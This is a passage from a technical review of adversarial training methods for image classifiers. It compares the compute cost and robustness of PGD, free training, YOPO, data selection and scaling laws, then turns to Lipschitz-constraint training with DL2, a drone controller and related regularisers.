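| Shafahi and colleagues | WideResNet | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | WideResNet | 7 | 6.4 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Gupta and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 10 | 6.2 | 11 | 7.7 |
| Gupta and colleagues | WideResNet | 10 | 6.7 | 11 | 7.7 |
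| Zhang and colleagues | WideResNet | 3 | 4.9 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | WideResNet | 10 | 11.6 | 11 | 7.7 |
| Householder paper | Small convolutional | 10 | 6.0 | 11 | 7.7 |
| Householder paper | Small convolutional | 40 | 20.5 | 41 | 27.7 |

On MNIST, an epoch with K search steps takes about 5.4 + 2.65·K seconds on one RTX 3090, so each search step takes about half as long as the rest of the training loop. The small batch size probably explains why search steps take relatively little time. With 30 images per batch, an epoch makes about 2,000 weight updates, and each one changes some 6.5 million weights regardless of batch size. Search steps don't update the weights. Larger batches would reduce the fixed part of the epoch time, so search steps would lengthen training by a larger factor.

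Zhang and colleagues' training times are harder to reconcile with either formula. Each extra step adds about 225 minutes, almost as long as their ordinary training run (233 minutes). Extrapolating to zero steps gives about 460 minutes, twice the ordinary run. If the adversarial runs had twice as many epochs, each step would take about half as long as an ordinary pass, as on MNIST.

Fixed overhead also means that cutting K saves less time than the pass count suggests. *TAET* (2025), which trains on data with very unequal class sizes, reports 85 seconds per epoch for 10 steps and 270 for 40, a ratio of 3.2 rather than the 3.7 expected from counting passes. The paper adopts 10 steps.

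Adding GPUs speeds up training only up to a point, because they can split the images in a batch but cannot run the search steps in parallel. Each step starts from the result of the one before. Shafahi and colleagues report that Xie and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with a 30-step search, using 128 GPUs and batches of 4,096 images, and that this took 31 times the computation of ordinary training. The number of steps, K, hardly affects memory use, because the program can discard the intermediate values of one step before it starts the next.

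### Free adversarial training

PGD training throws away most of what it computes. Seven backward passes move the input, and only the eighth changes the weights. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced, uses every backward pass for both. It trains on the same batch m times in a row:

```
for each batch of training pairs (x, y):
    repeat m times:
        one forward and backward pass at x + δ gives
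            g_θ = gradient of J with respect to θ
            g_x = gradient of J with respect to the input
        θ = θ − (learning rate) · g_θ
        δ = δ + ε · sign(g_x), clipped to [−ε, ε]
```

The perturbation δ carries over to the next batch as a starting point. The method divides the number of epochs by m, the number of replays per batch, to keep the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. Teymourian and colleagues, for example, use eight replays for 10 epochs, which takes about as much compute as 80 ordinary epochs.

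On CIFAR-10, free adversarial training with eight replays of each minibatch took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training and about a seventh of the time for 7-step PGD training. The free-trained network's accuracy was 46.82% under a 20-step PGD attack, one percentage point above the PGD-trained network, and 85.96% on clean images, about one point below it. On CIFAR-100, the free-trained network was more accurate on both clean and attacked images.

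Because the total number of passes is fixed, increasing the number of replays, m, means that the network returns to each image less often and trains on the same few images for longer stretches. On ImageNet with ε = 2/255, going from two replays to four raised accuracy under a 100-step attack from 36.25% to 43.40%, but eight replays lowered it to 40.00%. Clean accuracy fell steadily from 71.21% with two replays to 58.12% with eight. Gupta and colleagues object that finding a good m may take several runs, which uses up part of the saving.

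On ImageNet, free training produced clearly less robust networks than PGD. At ε = 4/255, a 50-layer network reached 31.82% robust accuracy with four replays and 36.32% with 2-step PGD, which took 3.46 times as long. Shafahi and colleagues closed most of that gap by using free training on a 152-layer network, which reached 35.99%. They estimate that it takes 2.4 times as long to train as the 50-layer one, which is still about 30% less time than the 2-step PGD run. The larger network also needs more compute for each prediction.

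*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) presents ATTA, a method that carries perturbations from one epoch to the next so that a short search can build on earlier ones. This makes memory a concern, because storing one perturbation per image in 32-bit numbers takes about 0.6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 and would take over 700 gigabytes for ImageNet at the usual resolution.

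### Confining the search to the first layer

A change to the input reaches the rest of the network only through the first layer. Zhang and colleagues use this to make most search steps cheap. Write p for the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. The gradient with respect to the input is p multiplied by the derivative of the first layer, and computing p is the expensive part. Their method, YOPO-m-n, works like this:

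1. Run a full forward and backward pass to get p.
2. Hold p fixed and take n search steps, each of which needs only the first layer.
3. Do this m times, add up the m weight gradients, and update the weights once.

YOPO-5-3 thus takes 15 search steps with five full passes. Zhang and colleagues derive the method from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition from control theory that an optimal sequence of decisions must meet. Their theorem assumes twice-differentiable layers, which rules out ReLU units.

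Freezing p would be exact if everything after the first layer were linear. When the first layer is a plain convolution with no activation, freezing p keeps the input gradient the same through all n steps, so n signed steps of length α amount to a single step of length n·α. YOPO-5-3 with α = 2/255 would then be a five-step search with steps of 6/255.

These are the results for a 34-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10, with a 20-step PGD attack:

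| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.03 | 0.00 | 233 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 90.07 | 39.18 | 1,134 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 89.65 | 43.85 | 1,574 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.30 | 47.04 | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.29 | 47.00 | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27 | 43.04 | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70 | 47.98 | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 trained 5.7 times faster than 10-step PGD, probably mostly because it ran for fewer epochs. Zhang and colleagues say an epoch of YOPO-5-3 takes about as much computation as an epoch of 5-step PGD, yet the 5-step run took 3.3 times as long in total. They expect YOPO to converge faster because all m passes contribute to the weight update. PGD might also have worked with a shorter schedule.

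YOPO's advantage over free training disappeared when Shafahi and colleagues trained the same 34-layer network with ten replays and the larger batch size that Zhang and colleagues had used. They got 48.03%. The two methods are closely related, and Zhang and colleagues describe free training as YOPO-m-1 with earlier weight updates.

The PGD rows seem to show large gains from extra search steps, even between five and ten. Some of the gain may come from letting the search reach farther from the original image. If the 3-step run also used steps of 2/255, its search could move a pixel by at most 6/255, short of the 8/255 budget. The same may be true of the MNIST results, where 10-step training gave 77.00% under a 40-step attack and 40-step training gave 96.56%, since ten steps of the usual 0.01 cover only a third of the MNIST budget.

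### Searching later, or for fewer examples

Gupta and colleagues train on unaltered images at first and only later search for adversarial examples. After adversarial training, they tested the final network on adversarial examples computed from its earlier weights. It classified those from the first epochs nearly as well as unaltered images, so they concluded that early adversarial examples contribute little.

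That inference is weak by itself, since an example can be useful to the current network and harmless to a later version of it. In a more direct and convincing test, networks were switched from ordinary to adversarial training at various epochs, and accuracy under 10-step PGD caught up within a few epochs of the switch. Networks that switched between epochs 55 and 85 did at least as well as the network trained adversarially throughout. Those that switched at 102 or 120 did worse, because the learning rate had dropped after epoch 100 and the weights could no longer move far enough. An ordinarily trained network that has fully converged is therefore a poor starting point. The automatic version of the method switches once the training loss comes within a set percentage of its recent average.

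Gupta and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 2.5 times, but their timings for the WideResNet imply about 1.9 times when switching at epoch 85 of 155 and 2.2 times when switching at epoch 100. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that FGSM can replace PGD for the first 20 epochs with some gain in robustness. The delay can also be combined with any of the searches that need less compute.

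Another way to save compute is to run PGD on only some examples. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) run 10-step PGD on a quarter of each batch. They sample that quarter with probabilities inversely proportional to the margin, which is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one. Images near the decision boundary are therefore chosen most often. The loss combines the adversarial quarter with the whole unaltered batch. A second version selects examples whose weight gradients point in the same direction as the batch average.

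On CIFAR-10, selection by margin gave 40.25% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 38.02% for full PGD training, 32.19% for selection by gradient and 30.23% for a random quarter of the examples. The ten-point gap between margin and random selection suggests that the choice of examples matters a great deal. The comparison with full PGD training is less certain because the attack may have been weak. An ordinarily trained network had 11.55% accuracy in this test, but 0% in other studies at 8/255. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack among their tests but report only PGD results.

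The time saved was also small. Training took 198.53 minutes instead of 255.62, a 22% reduction that the paper describes as nearly twofold. Based on the number of forward passes, searching on a quarter of the images should have saved about 60%. Searching on so few images probably leaves much of the GPU idle, and choosing the images also takes time.

### A penalty that needs no input gradients

The Householder method, from August 2026, avoids the search. It uses the fact that a ReLU layer with input vector z outputs (I − v·vᵀ)·z, where I is the identity matrix and v is the unit vector along z − |z|. For z = (3, −4), v is (0, −1) and the output is (3, 0), so the ReLU has changed z by (0, 4). The method passes this change through the remaining layers, without their ReLUs, to get a vector φ of changes in the class scores. Each ReLU layer has its own φ, and together these vectors indicate how the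 network's non-linear part can shift its output.

For every φ, training adds a penalty equal to the classification loss of the scores f(x) + γ·φ, measured against the network's own prediction at x, with γ drawn at random between −1 and 1. A small penalty means the prediction stays the same when the scores move along φ. All of this needs only forward computation and the usual backward pass for the weights.

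An epoch on MNIST takes 12.7 seconds, which corresponds to 2.8 PGD steps on the straight line above. Training with 40 steps takes 8.7 times as long. According to the paper, single-step methods still need less compute. The forward computation also grows with the number of layers, so the advantage would be smaller for a deep network.

Perturbation budgets in this paper are Euclidean distances, given relative to the length of the image vector, which is about 9.2 for MNIST. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent.

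| Relative budget | Ordinary | Householder | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
| 0.05 | 95.47 | 97.50 | 97.93 | 98.10 |
| 0.10 | 71.47 | 88.47 | 92.75 | 93.69 |
| 0.15 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |

The paper's main claim is that its method matches 3-step PGD up to a budget of 0.02 and 40-step PGD up to 0.012. Attacks at those budgets do little damage, since even the ordinary network loses less than one point of accuracy. The results at 0.10 and 0.15 are more informative. At 0.10, the penalty recovers 17 of the 22 points that 40-step PGD adds, which is a lot for a method that doesn't search for adversarial examples. It does much worse under the maximum norm, with 12.57% accuracy at a budget of 0.15 against 47.76% for 40-step PGD.

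The reported Householder network was also the best of 25 random initialisations. Training all 25 takes more computation than one 40-step PGD run of the same length. The paper acknowledges that it is unknown whether the method works on anything harder than MNIST.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Using the time saved by a faster search to train for more epochs on a fixed dataset soon reduces robustness. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues (2020) documented, where robust accuracy on test images declines during training while the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy holds steady.

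Early stopping is the simplest remedy for robust overfitting. After every epoch, the training script attacks a set of held-out images and saves the network if its robust accuracy is the best so far. With 1,000 held-out images and the same attack as in training, this adds about 2% to the computation spent finding adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy can't show when to stop, because it doesn't fall when robust accuracy does.

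Robust overfitting complicates comparisons between PGD and methods that use less compute. A PGD baseline taken from the end of a long schedule is less robust than it was at its best epoch, so a method with fewer adversarial epochs can beat it for that reason alone. Small leads over PGD, like the one-point lead of free training on CIFAR-10, are weak evidence of a better method unless both networks come from their best epoch.

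### Generated training images

New images allow longer training without repetition. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, to generate up to 50 million images in the style of CIFAR-10. They trained the classifier on these along with the real ones. The diffusion model learned from the same dataset as the classifier, so the method required no additional photographs. Huang and colleagues call it arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far.

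It brought accuracy under AutoAttack to 70.69%, with 10-step PGD, the TRADES loss and a WideResNet of 267 million parameters. The PGD-trained 18-layer networks described earlier reach about 50%. Network size, data and the training recipe all contribute to this gap, so it doesn't show how much the images alone help.

In 2026, Huang and colleagues kept this recipe and used the diffusion model a second time. They added a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features at an adversarial example towards the features that a frozen diffusion model computes from a noisy copy of the original image. They reported gains in clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

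### Scaling laws for CIFAR-10

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from network size and the amount of data. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than ordinary training. The researchers also had trouble reproducing some of the best published results exactly, which suggests that those results depend on small details of the set-up.

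In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues carried this further with over 200 training runs. They trained eight WideResNets of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, each seen about once, always with 10-step PGD at 8/255. The images came from generators of varying quality. For images as good as real ones, the fitted law is

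loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss is the TRADES loss on test images. It converts to accuracy under a 40-step attack by the fitted line

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss

With unlimited N and D, only the constant 0.48 remains, and accuracy levels off at 90%. Poorer generated images lower this limit because the law multiplies 0.48 by (1 + FID)^0.16, where FID is a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images. The best generator in the study had an FID of 1.65, which puts the limit at about 84%.

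The computation for a training run, in arithmetic operations, is about 7,822·N·D. The usual figure for language models is 6·N·D. The number here is so large because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, and because 10-step TRADES training takes the work of 27 forward passes per image. Minimising the loss for a given amount of computation C gives

N proportional to C^0.48, and D proportional to C^0.52

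With ten times the computation, the network should therefore be about three times larger and train on about 3.3 times as many images. Earlier work had used networks that were too large and trained them on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation as the 267-million-parameter model to train a 79-million-parameter model on more images, and it reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher. A network half the best size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, and it makes every later prediction faster.

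The largest run by Bartoldson and colleagues used 366 million parameters and 500 million training images, including repeats, and reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. If model size N and dataset size D grow in the optimal proportion, the part of the loss above the constant shrinks as C^−0.12, where C is computation, so halving it takes roughly 370 times the computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs of the 2024 generation, compared with about 1.4 × 10^21 operations for their largest run.

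### The comparison with people

To check whether a limit near 90% was plausible, three members of the team classified the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, and got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would have classified all the remaining images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer showed their labelled class clearly enough. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, such as seeing a dog in what had been a horse. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human figure to 96.46%. Training can also produce such images. The paper shows a 10-step training example that looks halfway between a horse and a dog but is still labelled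 "horse". This supports Addepalli and colleagues' complaint about conflicting labels at larger budgets.

The close match between 90.46% and the fitted limit is partly luck. A second formula in the same paper has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which converts to 87%. Both formulas extrapolate far beyond any existing training run. The people also misread the unaltered versions of more than a tenth of the 2,629 images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. AutoAttack designed the changes to fool the network, and an attack fitted to human vision would presumably cause people to make more errors. The study does establish that 100% is the wrong target at 8/255, because some of the altered images no longer show the object they are supposed to.

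### More search or more scale

All the runs behind the scaling law used ten search steps, so the law cannot be used to measure the value of a step directly, but it does allow a rough estimate. Cutting the search from ten steps to one reduces the work per image from 27 forward passes to 9, which frees enough computation to train three times as much. According to the law, the extra training lowers the part of the loss above the constant by 12%. This raises robust accuracy by about 3.4 points for the smallest network and dataset in the study, and by 1.2 points for the largest run.

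In the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, replacing the multi-step search with a single step lowered the score by 2.7 points with N-FGSM and 4.6 with a plain random start. If the drop is similar at other scales, a small project could do about as well by searching less and training more, while a large one should keep its search steps. The best one-step methods trail PGD by only half a point, which would favor using them, but nobody seems to have tested them on hundreds of millions of images, where a collapse late in training would be expensive.

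Using more than ten PGD steps is hard to justify, since the gains on CIFAR-10 are small and training time grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. Extra epochs on the original 50,000 images are the worst use of computation because of robust overfitting. Extra computation is better divided about equally between a larger network and more generated images, since either one alone gives diminishing returns. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that, in networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, additional generated images helped less and less when the network stayed the same size.

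### Scaling results from 2025 and 2026

Newer scaling studies mostly cover other tasks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models from about 25 million parameters to over a billion, and finds that the average success rate of its attacks falls by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Those attacks are random perturbations, geometric masks and naturally corrupted or restyled images. None uses gradients, so the trend is weak evidence of resistance to PGD.

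In text retrieval, *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) could fit a scaling law to robustness against attacks only after adversarial training, because robustness otherwise didn't change predictably as the models grew.

Extra computation can also be used when the model answers, instead of during training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that, in models that handle images and text, more computation per answer improves robustness if training has already enabled the model to apply its security instructions to attacked inputs. Adversarial training is one way to provide that ability.

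The most recent result is more encouraging about compute than the CIFAR-10 laws. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained language models of different sizes to detect spam and measured how much adversarial training each needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10%. The attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose which pieces of text to insert. The compute needed grew with model size N as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Compute for the original training grows in proportion to N, so adversarial training fell from about 0.3% of that compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

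Reaching a fixed target on a two-class task is much easier than gaining the last few points on CIFAR-10, which may be why the trends look so different. In the same experiments, no model of any size reached the target after training against a weaker attack that inserts random text.

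## Experiments with Lipschitz constraints

Nearly all the experiments so far train a network to keep predicting the correct label. Training for a Lipschitz constraint changes both the loss and the search, because a violation is a pair of inputs whose outputs differ too much given the distance between the inputs. The methods that use the most compute search for such pairs with dozens of PGD steps, while the one that uses the least picks the second input at random.

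### From a logical formula to a loss

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, built a system that turns logical formulas into losses. The formulas combine comparisons between numbers, such as a network's outputs, with "and", "or" and "not". The translation works like this:

- **a ≤ b** becomes max(a − b, 0).
- **a ≠ b** becomes a fixed positive number if a equals b, and zero otherwise.
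- **"and"** adds the two losses.
- **"or"** multiplies them.
- **"not"** has no loss of its own. The system pushes it inwards until it reaches a comparison, so "not (a ≤ b)" becomes b < a, which means b ≤ a and b ≠ a.

The resulting loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. Losses are never negative, so a sum is zero only if both parts are zero, and a product is zero if at least one part is.

One of Fischer and colleagues' constraints for CIFAR-100 requires the total probability of the five "people" classes (baby, boy, girl, man and woman) to be either very low or very high. If the limits are 0.05 and 0.95 and the total is 0.3, the loss is (0.3 − 0.05) × (0.95 − 0.3), or about 0.16, and it reaches zero at either limit. They applied 20 such group constraints to unlabelled images while training on labels for a fifth of the dataset. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 47.4%, and the share of test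 images that met the constraint rose from 74.8% to 90.9%.

That constraint applies to given images, so it needs no search, unlike a constraint that must hold for every z in some region. For the second kind, the system searches for a counterexample, a z that violates the formula, by minimising the loss of the formula's negation. It then updates the weights to minimise the loss of the original formula at that z.

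The region itself causes a difficulty. Suppose the formula requires that whenever z is within ε of x, the correct class's score exceeds δ. The loss of its negation is

max(0, ‖z − x‖ − ε) + max(0, score − δ)

When the two terms differ greatly in size, gradient descent tends to reduce mainly one of them. Fischer and colleagues therefore take simple input constraints, such as boxes, balls and line segments, out of the loss and use PGD to enforce them by projection after each step.

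### A search that moves two points

The Lipschitz constraint in *DL2* involves two training images, x and x′. For every valid image z in the ε-cube around x and every valid image z′ in the ε-cube around x′, it requires

‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ < L·‖z − z′‖

Here f gives the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and both distances are Euclidean. Leaving out the constant for exact equality, the translation gives two losses:

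search: max(0, L·‖z − z′‖ − ‖f(z) − f(z′)‖)

training: max(0, ‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ − L·‖z − z′‖)

Each search step moves both points. It pushes the outputs apart and pulls the inputs together, then clips each point to its own cube.

For a one-variable example, let f(t) = 2·max(0, t − 0.5), with x = 0.2, x′ = 0.8, ε = 0.1, L = 1.1 and steps of 0.05.

| Pair | z | z′ | Output change ÷ input change | Search loss | Training loss |
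|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 ÷ 0.60 = 1.00 | 0.06 | 0 |
| After one step | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.70 ÷ 0.60 = 1.17 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Worst pair in the cubes | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 ÷ 0.60 = 1.33 | 0 | 0.14 |

At the start, the constraint holds and the training loss is flat, but the search loss still has a nonzero slope. The search loss becomes flat at the first violation, so the search stops after one step with a ratio of 1.17 and never reaches the worst pair.

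The example also shows a weakness of using two different images. The slope of f is 2 everywhere above 0.5, including at x′, but no pair drawn from these two cubes has a ratio above 1.33, so even an exact search would find no violation of L = 1.4. The same problem occurs on MNIST with ε = 0.3. Two different digits almost always have a pixel that is white in one and black in the other, and that pixel still differs by at least 0.4 after each image moves by up to 0.3. The two points therefore stay far apart, and the constraint does little to limit how steep the network is around a single image. Lipschitz robustness, as Casadio and colleagues define it, does limit the local slope because it compares x with nearby points.

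The DL2 loss gives little weight to Lipschitz violations between inputs that are close together. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) point out in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* that DL2 measures violations by absolute size, so it penalises 21,000 ≤ 20,000 a thousand times more than 21 ≤ 20. With L = 1, two inputs 0.001 apart whose outputs differ by ten times that distance have a loss of 0.009, while two inputs 1 apart whose outputs differ by 1.1 have a loss of 0.1.

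### Results and running times for DL2

Fischer and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a smaller convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. The budget was 0.3 in all experiments. In each cell with an arrow, the first result is from ordinary training and the second is from training with the constraint. The paper calls constraint security "constraint accuracy".

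| Dataset | Search steps | L | Clean accuracy (%) | Constraint security (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 0.1 | 99.62 → 99.56 | 0 → 100.00 | 12.2 → 67.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 0.3 | 92.79 → 81.10 | 0 → 98.64 | 7.6 → 401.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 1.0 | 92.11 → 92.05 | 0 → 99.55 | 40.0 → 287.6 |

The constraint barely reduced accuracy on two datasets but reduced it by nearly twelve points on the third. Its effect on confidence must have been much larger. MNIST images have an average length of about 9.2, and two images of that length are at most 13 apart, because pixel values are never negative. With L = 0.1, their score vectors can differ by at most 1.3. The correct class can then lead another class by about 0.9 on average, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 22% with ten classes. Accuracy can remain high at such low confidence because the predicted label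 is the class with the highest score, however small its lead.

A version without a search applies the constraint only to pairs of unaltered training images, with L = 1 on all three datasets. Constraint satisfaction rose from 5–10% to over 99%, and accuracy fell by 1.6 points on MNIST, 3.6 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.8 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST drop is odd because the searched constraint with L = 0.1 is stricter, yet it lowered accuracy by only 0.06 points. Any network that meets the stricter constraint also meets this one, since the unaltered images lie inside the cubes. The extra drop in accuracy must therefore come from how the optimisation went, unless the search missed violations. The large drop on Fashion-MNIST may have the same cause, since the paper gives a single result per setting.

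Another result from the same experiments gives a stronger reason for caution about the search. Fischer and colleagues trained for a high probability of the correct class throughout the cube, and they report that 99.95% of CIFAR-10 images met this constraint, with a clean accuracy of 92.18%. If the constraint uses the true labels, as the paper's notation indicates, these two figures cannot both be right, because a misclassified image breaks the constraint before anyone alters it. The budget of 0.3 is also almost ten times the customary 8/255, at which the best network described earlier reached 73.71%. Whatever went wrong could also have inflated the Lipschitz results, which come from the same experiments and were not checked with a stronger outside attack.

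The paper summarizes the increase in running time as "roughly 10x" for constraints that need a search and about 2x for those that don't. For the Lipschitz constraint, the measured increase is 5.6x on MNIST, 53x on Fashion-MNIST and 7.2x on CIFAR-10. A 200-epoch run on Fashion-MNIST takes 22 hours with the constraint and 25 minutes without it.

The number of search steps explains two of these ratios. If training splits each batch into pairs, every image needs K forward and backward passes for the search, one for the constraint loss and one for the ordinary loss. The expected ratio is therefore K + 2, which is 52 for Fashion-MNIST and 7 for CIFAR-10, very close to the measurements. Without a search, the expected ratio is 2, and the measured ratios are between 1.6 and 1.9. The MNIST time fits a search of about four steps, so either the timing or the listed 50 steps is probably wrong. Projection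 clips pixels, which takes very little time compared with running the network, although Fischer and colleagues attribute the overhead to it.

### Physical limits and a drone controller

Flinkow and colleagues tested their box-shaped search regions on a controller for a gliding drone modelled on a winged seed. A network with about 2,500 weights takes six measurements as input and sets the position of the drone's centre of mass, a number between 0.181 and 0.193. The drone should follow a straight descending line.

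The ranges of the measurements define the box. Forward speed, for example, runs from 0.97 to 3.49 metres per second, pitch angle from −0.97 to −0.07 radians, and horizontal position from 0.48 to 41.71 metres. A requirement can narrow these ranges further, for instance to heights within two metres of the line. A box cannot express "close to the line" exactly, because the allowed heights depend on the horizontal position. Flinkow and colleagues therefore set the height range using the horizontal position of the original data point. As written, this does not restrict the horizontal position of the searched point, so the box also contains points far from the line.

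A step size that suits the pitch angle in such a box could be far too small for the position. The researchers therefore used a modified version of APGD, which sets its own step sizes, and a method called GradNorm to balance the prediction loss against the constraint loss automatically.

The Lipschitz constraint fixes one point at the data point x₀ and requires |f(x₀) − f(x)| ≤ 0.3·‖x₀ − x‖ for every x in the box. Unlike the search in *DL2*, this search maximises the violation, so it can continue past the first violation it finds. Until then it has no gradient to follow, which makes restarts more useful. The experiment used 50 steps and 80 restarts, or 4,000 gradient computations per input, which is practical only for a very small network.

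The next table gives constraint security, in per cent, for this requirement and three others. The last column gives the DL2 network's prediction error as a multiple of the ordinary network's.

| Requirement | Ordinary | DL2 loss | Fuzzy-logic loss | Error with DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 34.38 | 98.44 | 98.44 | 1.8× |
| Close to the line at a suitable angle: moderate output | 0.00 | 95.31 | 82.81–85.94 | 2.9× |
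| Above the line, fast and pitching down: pitch up | 0.00 | 95.31 | 92.19 | 3.4× |
| Lipschitz, L = 0.3 | 0.00 | 71.88 | 93.75 | 5.1× |

The Lipschitz requirement reduced precision the most. The root-mean-square error rose from 0.00036 (3% of the output range) to 0.0018 (15%) with the DL2 loss and 0.0022 (18%) with the fuzzy-logic loss. If the target values were spread evenly over the range, a controller that always gave the middle value would have an error of 0.0035. The fuzzy-logic network's error is more than 60% of that. These errors compare outputs with target values, so they don't show how much worse the drone would fly.

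The fuzzy-logic loss did better than DL2 only on the Lipschitz requirement, probably because it measures violations relative to the size of the numbers being compared. If r is the ratio of output change to input change, divided by L, the loss for a violation is (r − 1)/(r + 1). This depends only on r, so a steep slope counts as much over a short distance as over a long one. The evidence is thin, though, because every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 test inputs and a difference between the two losses of 46 inputs against 60.

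The value L = 0.3 probably applies to rescaled inputs and outputs. In physical units the output range is 0.012 wide, so two inputs more than 0.04 apart could violate the constraint only if an output fell outside that range. Yet the ordinary network violated it on 42% of inputs drawn at random from the box.

### One gradient instead of a long search

Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, replaced the long search with a single gradient computation. The application was a Wasserstein GAN, in which one network generates images and a second, called the critic, scores them. The theory requires the critic to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Terjék adds the penalty

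max(0, |f(x) − f(x + r)| / ‖r‖ − K)²

where K is the target constant and r is a displacement chosen to make the ratio large.

For small r, the squared change in the output, ‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖², is close to rᵀJᵀJr, where the matrix J contains the slope of each output with respect to each input. The output therefore changes fastest when r points along the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ. Power iteration finds this eigenvector by starting with a random direction, multiplying by JᵀJ, rescaling to length 1 and repeating. The gradient of the squared change is 2JᵀJr, so one backward pass computes the product without forming JᵀJ.

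Terjék uses one iteration. A critic has a single output, so J is the gradient g, and JᵀJr is a multiple of g. One iteration from any starting direction therefore gives the gradient direction, as long as the critic is nearly linear over the distance used. A classifier with ten scores may need more iterations. Terjék then draws the length of r at random, from 0.1 to 10 in the CIFAR-10 experiment, to apply the penalty at several scales.

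Earlier work had penalised the same ratio for random pairs and found that this worked only on toy datasets. Terjék attributes this to random pairs falling far short of the largest violation. Geometry supports this explanation for functions with one output, because in d dimensions the slope along a random direction is typically 1/√d of the steepest slope, or about 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Each power iteration takes one backward pass, and Terjék estimates that the method takes about as long to run as penalties on the gradient's length. In the same code, the new penalty gave better CIFAR-10 images than a gradient penalty, with an average FID of 12.96 against a best of 15.42 (lower is better). On large photographs of faces it did worse, with an FID of 14.65 against 8.69. The length of the critic's gradient settled at about 5, well above the target of K = 1. The main experiments measure image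 quality and do not include attacks on a trained classifier, so they are weak evidence about robustness.

### A reused set of pairs

*CLIP* (Bungert, Raab and colleagues, 2021) saves computation by keeping its pairs from one batch to the next. The name stands for "cheap Lipschitz training" and is unrelated to the image-and-text model. The training loss is the ordinary loss plus λ times the largest ratio found in the stored set of pairs. Since there is no target L, this penalty always pushes the estimated Lipschitz constant down.

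At each batch, both points of every stored pair take one step up the gradient of their ratio Q:

x ← x + τ·Q·∇ₓQ, and the same for x′

The factor Q makes the steps longer for steep pairs. The weights change only a little between batches, so the pairs can follow the steep regions of the network over the course of training. As in free adversarial training, the input gradient can reuse most of the computation from the weight update. The amount of computation then depends on the number of pairs. Bungert and colleagues set aside 6,000 training images and paired them with noisy copies. Updating all 6,000 pairs at every batch would take far more computation than the batch itself, so the method adds little computation only if each update uses a small part of the set. Bungert and colleagues report no running times.

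The weight λ increases whenever accuracy on the training data is above a chosen target and decreases otherwise. The table shows test results in per cent for three of the targets, with a 100-step PGD attack of Euclidean size 2.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 89.8 | 71.8 | 25.3 |
| MNIST | CLIP, target 95% | 90.7 | 70.3 | 24.4 |
| MNIST | CLIP, target 90% | 91.6 | 78.0 | 36.2 |
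| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 92.0 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CLIP, target 85% | 83.1 | 31.9 | 14.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Penalty on weight size, target 85% | 85.4 | 34.2 | 10.2 |

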